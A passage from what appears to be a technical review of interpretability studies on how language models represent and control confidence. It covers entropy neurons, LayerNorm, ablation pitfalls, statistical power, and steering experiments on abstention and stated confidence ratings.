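Here H is the entropy before the new token, S is that token's surprise, and H′ is the entropy after it. For example, a token with a probability of 0.05 has a surprise of about 3 nats, so if H is 1 nat, (S − H)/H is about 2. The sensitivity a was similar in chat and on web text. The constant β was strongly negative only in chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

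This experiment shows that surprising tokens raise entropy, and the steering suggests that the surprise representation contributes to this effect. Neither steering experiment reports a control with random directions of the same length, but random damage would not easily explain why steering towards low surprise made the model more certain.

The entropy and surprise experiments used different layers, strengths and contexts, which makes their results harder to compare. Those choices could partly explain the null result for entropy.

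### Backups and counterweights

Ablating a component may do little because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect and noisy compensation after ablating single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer.

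*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Three heads help the model complete "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person in the sentence. The margin between the two names is originally 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

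Ablating components jointly can show whether a component that does little on its own is a backup for others. Gong and colleagues measured each component's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main components. A backup's effect grows after the removal, while an irrelevant component's stays near zero. Joint ablation also needs a fair control. Hoang and colleagues compared each set of features with random sets of the same size and similar activation frequency and strength. Ablating the chosen sets lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by 4.3 to 82.1 points.

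Patel and colleagues could apply this check by ablating all 137 error features together. In G. and Lindsey's experiment, the model may also represent entropy along other directions. Their results support this, because the curves for the model's own chat responses and for other text lie in nearly perpendicular directions. But they used the chat curve to steer the model on web text. Repeating that test with a curve fitted to web text, or with both curves at once, would show whether they had used the wrong directions.

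*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some components always push against the main one, so weakening the main one also weakens the opposition. This disputes the idea that backups switch on after damage. On a true-or-false task in four models, the researchers moved the main neurons' signal gradually from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer. The contributions of 68 of 81 later components changed roughly linearly with this signal, and 52 of these components opposed the main neurons. On this account, an ablation tests only one edit size, and testing several is more informative.

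### Edits that are too small

Small changes to a language model's activations can have little effect later in the network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated residual-stream vectors at an early layer towards various directions and measured the effect near the end of the network. The effect stayed small up to a certain angle and then grew. They found these plateaus in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the two that Patel and colleagues studied.

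Zero ablation can remove only a feature's existing activation. Patel and colleagues' error features differed much less between groups than their strongest uncertainty features did, so the edits may have been smaller. To check this, researchers could steer each feature over a range of strengths and compare the effects with those of random directions of the same length. G. and Lindsey varied the target and went beyond the bin averages, which makes a plateau less likely in their study. But the entropy and surprise results are hard to compare without the lengths of the edits.

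Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined SAEs trained on a toy model whose true features were known. In one poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 learned features that best matched true ones never fired when the true feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In some cases, steering along the same learned direction still had a strong and specific effect.

A feature's average effect can also be small because the feature is rarely active. If an error feature is active on 2 per cent of questions and ablating it raises entropy by 0.05 nats on each of those, the average change over all questions is 0.001 nats, the same as the average for Llama. Patel and colleagues could check this by reporting each feature's effect only on the questions where it was active.

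### The wrong layer or position

An edit can fail because it is made in the wrong place. Kumaran and colleagues could raise or lower a model's stated confidence by steering at a token next to its answer, with the strongest effects at layers 21 to 25, but steering at the token after that did not work. Editing one position may also leave the same information elsewhere. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that suppressing a feature in an image classifier at its most active location had almost no effect. Suppressing it everywhere had a larger effect but changed no predictions.

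Patel and colleagues ablated features only at the final token. If an error feature is also active earlier in the question, attention in later layers can still read its information from those earlier positions. Ablating the feature at every position would test this. The gradient method of Guo and colleagues takes less compute and can give an initial estimate of which layers and positions the output is sensitive to.

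The choice of layers matters more for G. and Lindsey. They steered entropy only up to layer 20 but steered surprise up to layer 39, and they found that the arrangement of the bin averages for the model's own responses changes at about layer 20. Steering both quantities at the same layers, with edits of equal length, would make the contrast much more convincing.

### Effects on outputs that nobody measured

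A feature may affect something other than the output the researchers chose to measure. Accuracy is an especially coarse measure because it changes only when the model's top answer does. Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that when a model is right 99.5 per cent of the time, ablation can lower its confidence considerably without changing its accuracy. The log-probability of the correct answer still changes in such cases.

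Measures of confidence can also respond differently to the same edit. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the direction that best controlled a model's probability of backtracking was poor at changing its stated confidence. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), steering changed the log-probability of a model's chosen answer but had no detectable effect on that of the correct answer.

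Patel and colleagues measured entropy as well as accuracy, which is better than measuring accuracy alone. But they report average signed changes for the error features, so increases on some questions could cancel decreases on others. The average absolute change would reveal any such cancellation. An error feature might also matter only when a model explains its answer or decides whether to abstain, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice tests cannot rule this out.

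G. and Lindsey tested entropy itself, which is the right output for their claim. In the chat contexts, a low starting entropy could have left little room for decreases, but it left plenty for increases. Their study also shows that the choice of output matters. The model could report whether someone else had written the start of its response, and changing its activations within the space of the entropy and surprise curves did not alter its report.

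### Too little data

A small experiment can miss a real effect. The minimum detectable effect is the size that a test would find significant 80 per cent of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating it in advance to decide whether an evaluation is worth running. For accuracy before and after an edit, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) shows that it depends on the share p of answers that switch between right and wrong, as well as the number n of questions:

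minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.80 √(p / n)

Patel and colleagues had about 7,021 discovery questions. If a single ablation switched 1 per cent of answers, they could detect a change in accuracy of about 0.33 percentage points. Low power is therefore unlikely to have made them miss a large effect on accuracy, although it could have hidden many small ones.

G. and Lindsey had only eight contexts of each kind. With eight paired measurements, a standard t-test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average change of about 1.2 standard deviations. If the response varied between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, that change would be about 0.12 nats. A test this sensitive can rule out a slope near 1, but not a weak effect. A confidence interval for the slope, calculated across more contexts, would show how large an effect is still possible.

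### A more thorough null result

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to rule out several of these explanations together. Liu studied a type of error in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes reasoned its way to a wrong answer on medical questions it usually answered correctly. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6 per cent accuracy, against 66.7 per cent for always guessing the more common type.

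Liu then tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, varying the direction, layer, position and strength, and none clearly improved accuracy. The same code did change the model's tendency to refuse requests, and this positive control makes a programming error unlikely. Such errors are easy to make. For example, Huang found that existing code meant to disable one attention head actually removed a mixture of several, and its ranking of the heads had almost no relation to the correct one.

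The information may still matter despite the 29 failed attempts, because accuracy fell by 3.6 points when Liu used a different method to erase it from the activations. Erasing random directions did no damage.

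## Features whose alteration changes confidence

Altering some components of a language model changes its confidence. The best understood of these components are a few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 and other older models. Researchers found them by examining the models' weights, without correlating activations with entropy. Experiments in 2026 moved on to larger models and to behaviour users would notice, such as declining to answer or giving a confidence rating.

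### How entropy neurons work

Katz and Belinkov reported in 2023 that GPT-2 has neurons with unusually large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues rediscovered them in 2024 and called them entropy neurons, because increasing their activations changed the output entropy more than increasing other neurons' activations did. Stolfo and colleagues worked out the mechanism later that year.

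To find the neurons, they took each last-layer neuron's output direction w and computed its cosine similarity with the unembedding direction u_t of every token t. They looked for a large ‖w‖ combined with a small

LogitVar(w) = variance over t of (u_t · w) / (‖u_t‖ ‖w‖)

A small variance means the neuron shifts all the logits by roughly the same amount, which cancels in the softmax. Training penalises large weights, so weights this large would probably have shrunk if the neuron had no useful effect.

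The explanation involves LayerNorm, the normalisation step that subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons add to the residual stream almost exclusively along those directions. Their effect on confidence follows in five steps:

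1. The neuron adds a large vector that hardly changes the logits directly.
2. The residual-stream vector becomes longer.
3. The final LayerNorm divides the whole vector by a larger number.
4. The part of the vector that does affect the logits shrinks, so the differences between logits shrink too.
5. The softmax gives a flatter distribution, which has higher entropy but the same order of tokens.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the part of the vector that determines them has length 8. If the neuron adds a component of length 6 at right angles to that part, the vector's length rises from 8 to 10. The logits become 3.2, 1.6 and 0, the top probability falls from 0.87 to 0.80, and entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.58 nats.

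Lowering the model's confidence in this way hedges against mistakes. If the first token is right, the loss rises slightly, from 0.14 to 0.22. If the third token is right, the loss falls from 4.14 to 3.42. Stolfo and colleagues saw the same pattern on web text when they capped neuron 11.2378 (number 2,378 in layer 11, the last layer), one of GPT-2 Small's strongest entropy neurons, at its average activation. When uncapped, the neuron slightly raised the loss on correct predictions and reduced the largest losses on confident mistakes.

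### Total and direct effects

To test whether the effect really passes through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated one neuron at a time on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured each ablation's effect on the loss in two ways:

total effect = average |loss after ablation − original loss|

direct effect = the same average, with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value

The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

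The comparison is somewhat lopsided. The researchers chose the six entropy neurons because their weights implied a small direct effect, but did not match the random neurons to them for weight size, so most of the random neurons probably could not change the vector's length much. Still, the entropy neurons also had a large total effect, which a small direct effect does not guarantee.

The ratio 1 − direct/total roughly estimates the share of the effect that depends on LayerNorm. It was about 80 per cent in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but about 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating such neurons changed entropy but rarely changed the most probable token, as expected from the mechanism.

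Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which change confidence without relying on LayerNorm. These neurons move the output distribution towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training text. In Pythia-410M, the output was generally closer to those frequencies when entropy was high. One neuron raises entropy by moving the output towards them, even though it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

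### Opposite signs on repeated text

An experiment on repeated text shows how a neuron's correlation with entropy can mislead. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages to make 200-token sequences. GPT-2 Small was much more confident in the second half, where it could copy from the first. Neuron 11.2378 was also more active there, so high activation coincided with low entropy.

The researchers then capped the neuron's activation in the second half at its average from the first half, and entropy fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron had therefore been raising entropy where entropy was low. Suppose entropy averages 4 nats in the first half and 1 nat in the second, and capping the neuron lowers the second figure to 0.3. The neuron then adds 0.7 nats of uncertainty. Like the thermostat in the earlier example, it partly cancels a change with another cause. Someone who saw only the correlation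 might wrongly conclude that the neuron makes the model more confident.

The experiment gave consistent results for naturally occurring repetition in web text. It does not show that the neuron is most active wherever the model is confident, since models can be confident for reasons other than repetition. Entropy neurons also do not all act in the same direction. Capping two others, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly raised entropy on the repeated text, possibly because the residual stream already has a component along the directions with little effect on the logits. A neuron that writes against that component would shorten the residual stream vector instead of lengthening it.

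### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons act through LayerNorm, removing LayerNorm should disable them. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it by dividing by a fixed average instead of each vector's own standard deviation. They did this one LayerNorm at a time, fine-tuning the model between steps so that it could adjust. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy by the same amount but kept its LayerNorm.

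Mean-ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 text sequences noticeably changed the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The effect was also much weaker in the fine-tuned control than in the original, so fine-tuning alone accounts for part of the reduction in the effect.

The complete disappearance is not very surprising, because once the divisor is fixed, a vector that hardly affects the logits directly has no other way to affect them. But the experiment does rule out the possibility that the neurons took on a new function during fine-tuning.

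The model without LayerNorm was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. The average gap between its probabilities and its accuracy was larger, at 0.034. (The paper gives 0.0019 for the original, probably a misprint for 0.019, since the accompanying interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons is only one reason for the overconfidence.

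They also measure the error in direct logit attribution from treating the final divisor as fixed. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the average error was about 49 per cent of the average size of the true direct effect.

### The link to induction heads

The activity of entropy neurons on repeated text comes at least partly from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues disabled GPT-2 Small's strongest induction head by forcing it to attend to the first token of the text, and the average activation of neuron 11.2378 dropped significantly. Disabling two more induction heads brought the neuron's activation close to its level on text without repetition. The study used randomly chosen heads from the same layers as a baseline.

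Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, looked for the same link in question answering where the prompt includes a document containing the answer, focusing on questions with strong induction-head activity. Ablating the five strongest induction heads lowered the entropy neurons' overall activation in all three models tested, while ablating five random heads made little difference. In a separate test, ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered output entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer hardly changed it.

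Induction heads therefore seem to affect confidence in two ways. They help the model copy the answer, which lowers entropy, and they activate entropy neurons, which raise it. Copying appears to have the larger effect, since ablating the heads raised entropy overall. The two experiments do not show how much entropy the heads add through the entropy neurons, because each tested only half of the path.

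Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this makes entropy a poor warning sign for answers based on documents, since a correctly copied answer may look too uncertain. They multiplied entropy by a score that is high when induction heads are inactive. On one dataset, this raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-2-13B's false answers to 0.73, from 0.62 with maximum entropy alone. The improvement is useful but gives little evidence about entropy neurons, because the induction score alone had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73 in the four settings tested. Combining it with entropy could therefore help even if entropy neurons did nothing.

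### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) asked whether models use confidence to decide when to answer. They first gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The first prompt did not include that option, so the confidence measured there could not simply reflect a preference for abstaining.

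GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. An increase of 0.1 in its original confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor in a regression that also included question difficulty, the availability of relevant information on Wikipedia and the question's wording. Confidence alone still left most of the variation unexplained (pseudo-R² = 0.106).

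The causal test used Gemma 3 27B. For each question, the researchers calculated a margin, the probability of the best real answer minus the probability of abstaining. They averaged the residual stream at the last prompt token separately over 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the contrast does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

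On 500 other questions, the model abstained 28.2 per cent of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

In a mediation analysis, the researchers then attributed 67.1 per cent of the effect to the change in the margin between the best answer and abstention. They attributed another 26.2 per cent to a "policy shift", their term for the change in how often the model abstained at a given level of confidence. By the same arithmetic, the remaining direct effect would account for another 39 per cent. The shares total more than 100 per cent because effects in a logistic model do not add up exactly.

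A more serious problem with the 67 per cent figure is that the first intermediate is a change in the margin, which determines whether Gemma abstains. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative, meaning that abstaining was more probable than every real answer. The change in margin is therefore bound to explain much of the change in abstention, whether or not the model has a separate representation of confidence that drives the decision.

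A similar objection applies to the steering vector, which could partly encode how likely the model is to output "5", the number of the abstention option. Abstaining had an average probability of 0.12 on the high-margin questions and 0.27 on the low-margin ones, while the best real answer had 0.64 and 0.29.

Steering towards high confidence raised the probability of the best real answer, but this would happen even if steering only suppressed the abstention option, "5". Without steering, the best real answer averaged 0.37 and the "5" averaged 0.25. Removing the "5" and rescaling the rest would raise 0.37 to about 0.49. A cleaner test would steer the model on the original four-option prompt and check whether the top probability changes.

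A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), avoids this overlap by having models answer a question and rate their confidence before the prompt mentions abstention. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction associated with those ratings changed whether the model later stood by its answer or withdrew it. Because the direction came from the first stage, when abstention was not yet an option, it cannot simply encode the probability of abstaining.

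In the follow-up, stated confidence ratings predicted later abstention better than they predicted correctness, with AUROCs 0.05 to 0.26 higher across eight combinations of model and dataset. For calibrated answer probabilities, the median difference was only about 0.02. Kumaran interprets stated confidence as the model's readiness to commit to an answer. If that is right, steering stated confidence may change how readily a model answers without changing its estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

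### How a model produces a confidence rating

Kumaran and colleagues also ran a companion study of stated confidence to find out when a model computes its rating. The model might compute it only when prompted for one, or it might compute something like a rating as it finishes its answer and store the result for later. They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on general-knowledge questions.

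They compared steering at three positions: the newline right after the answer, the token after that newline, and the colon after which the model gives its rating. Steering worked at the newline but not at the next token. It also worked at the colon, but mostly at layers 30 to 35, which are later than the layers where it worked at the newline. This order fits the idea that the model stores the information at the newline and uses it at the colon.

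Several other interventions support the same account. The researchers replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages, which reduced stated confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the newline's original activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation recovered none.

Swapping the newline activations of two questions also changed the model's confidence ratings. Ratings fell when a high-confidence question received the activation from a low-confidence one, and rose in the opposite case. These shifts were larger than those from control swaps between questions with similar ratings, which account for the disruption that any swap causes. This is good evidence that the newline carries information about confidence and not just about the content of the answer.

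To trace how information reaches the rating, the researchers prevented some positions from attending to others. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the newline changed about 21 per cent of ratings. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10 per cent, no more than a control did. With the full prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the newline had no effect. The information may instead reach the colon through the many tokens in between, since preventing all later tokens from attending to the newline changed 20 per cent of ratings.

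The stored information seems to include more than token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10 per cent of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the newline explained a further 38 per cent. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first token, did not change the rating.

Only some of these results carried over to Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Restoring or swapping the newline's activation still changed the model's confidence ratings, but mean ablation at the newline did not. Information about confidence was also present near the end of the model's written reasoning, and could have served as a backup when the newline was ablated.

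### Boosting 20 uncertainty features

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (August 2026), Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi tested whether the same features control several ways of expressing uncertainty. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories about hidden objects. If a pencil is in one of three boxes and the story rules out two, the answer is certain. If the story rules out only one, the model should write that the pencil "might" be in a given box, answer "I don't know" or give a low confidence rating, depending on the prompt.

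The features came from transcoders instead of SAEs. The researchers looked for features that activated differently on certain and uncertain stories and also pushed the output towards "might" or "could" and away from "is" or "did". They selected these features on stories the model had handled correctly, then boosted the top 20 on stories where it had been overconfident.

| Way of expressing uncertainty | Overconfident errors | Corrected by boosting |
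|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The first result follows partly from how the features were chosen, which was for promoting "might" and "could". The 30 corrected abstentions are more informative because they required different words. On the errors, the model gave the highest rating, 5, an average probability of 0.95. Boosting the features lowered the expected rating slightly but almost never changed the most probable one.

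Suppressing the 20 uncertainty features reduced the share of suitably uncertain answers from 99 per cent to zero on uncertain stories that the model had handled correctly. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features on the certain stories changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small set of features overrides it. The null result could also mean that other features compensated for the suppressed ones.

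The researchers boosted the features only on known errors, so these corrections do not show that the model became better at judging uncertainty. In another task, boosting also made answers about probable events more hesitant. For example, an answer about kindling changed from "someone can start a fire" to "someone could start a fire". A fairer test of improvement would apply the same boost to every story and count the new errors on the stories that involve no uncertainty.

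### Ruling out general disruption

Steering can change confidence just by disrupting the model's normal computation. The table lists the controls for this that four studies describe in their main text and methods.

| Study | Random comparison | Control position | Normal-range check | Removal or replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | random neurons and heads | no | no, but neurons were set to average activations | yes |
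| Kumaran and colleagues, abstention | no | no | no | no |
| Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence | no random directions, but swaps between similar ratings | yes | yes | yes |
| Mazzaccara and colleagues | random features | no | no | yes |

The abstention study has the fewest controls, but its results make general disruption unlikely. Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, whereas damage would more often push the model the same way both times. Under the strongest steering towards high confidence, Gemma answered 93 per cent of the questions and got 53.7 per cent of those right, close to the 55.1 per cent it got right on the full set of 1,000 questions without steering or an option to abstain. A badly disrupted model would have been closer to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

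Random directions would still be a useful control, because they would show whether this particular vector matters. Completely random directions may be too weak a control, since models often respond little to small changes in arbitrary directions. A stricter control would be to split the questions randomly into two groups of 25, take the difference between the groups' average activations, and scale it to the length of the confidence vector. Repeating this with many random splits would give the distribution of changes in abstention expected by chance.

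In the study of stated confidence, the control that steers at the token after the newline shows that the location matters. It does not test the direction, because another vector at the newline might also have changed the stated confidence. The swaps between questions with similar ratings are better evidence that the direction matters.

In the study by Mazzaccara and colleagues, as in the ablation studies discussed earlier, random features are a fair comparison only if they were active on the same stories as the features being tested.

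### Activations outside the normal range

An edit may also produce activations that never occur in ordinary use, and the model's response to them is weak evidence of how it normally works. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this in their study of stated confidence by comparing steered activations with the natural variation between questions. They conclude that all their edits stayed within that range, but their table does not support this for the stronger of the two main steering settings.

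At the newline, activations from different questions usually had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, or an angle of at most about 3.6 degrees. The weaker setting stayed within that range, at 0.999. The stronger setting fell outside it, at 0.992 to 0.994, or about 6 to 7 degrees. This probably does not undermine the main result, because even steering at half the weaker setting had some effect on confidence.

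Cosine similarity is also an insensitive measure here. Activations from unrelated questions are already 99.8 per cent similar, so a large shared component may be hiding the differences that matter. Subtracting the average activation before computing similarity would make the check more sensitive.

The abstention study used the same model and steered by at most 6 per cent of the residual stream's typical length, which matches the weaker setting in the study of stated confidence. This is reassuring, although the prompts, positions and layers differed. Mazzaccara and colleagues had to multiply activations by 2.5 to correct 32 of the 34 verbal errors, but a factor of 1.5 corrected 23, so the effect does not depend entirely on extreme values.

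### Does the model normally use the direction?

A direction can have a specific effect on confidence within the normal range and still explain little of the model's ordinary confidence. Suppose moving one unit along a direction raises entropy by 0.2 nats, but the activation along it has a standard deviation of only 0.1 units across ordinary questions. A change of one standard deviation then shifts entropy by about 0.02 nats. If the standard deviation of entropy is 0.5 nats, the direction's own effect accounts for only about 0.16 per cent of the variance in entropy. Steering by ten units could still raise entropy by 2 nats if the effect stayed linear.

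Experiments that remove or exchange natural variation in a feature's activity give better evidence of how a model normally uses the feature. Capping neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small at the level it usually reaches on unrepeated text removed only the extra activity caused by repetition, and entropy fell by up to 70 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model normally uses the neuron to limit its confidence on repeated text. The swaps in the study of stated confidence are similarly convincing because the model itself had produced each transferred activation, although never in combination with the new question.

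The abstention study has no equivalent test. Researchers could replace each question's component along the steering vector with its average over all questions, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model normally relies on that component, its decisions to abstain should then follow its original confidence less closely.
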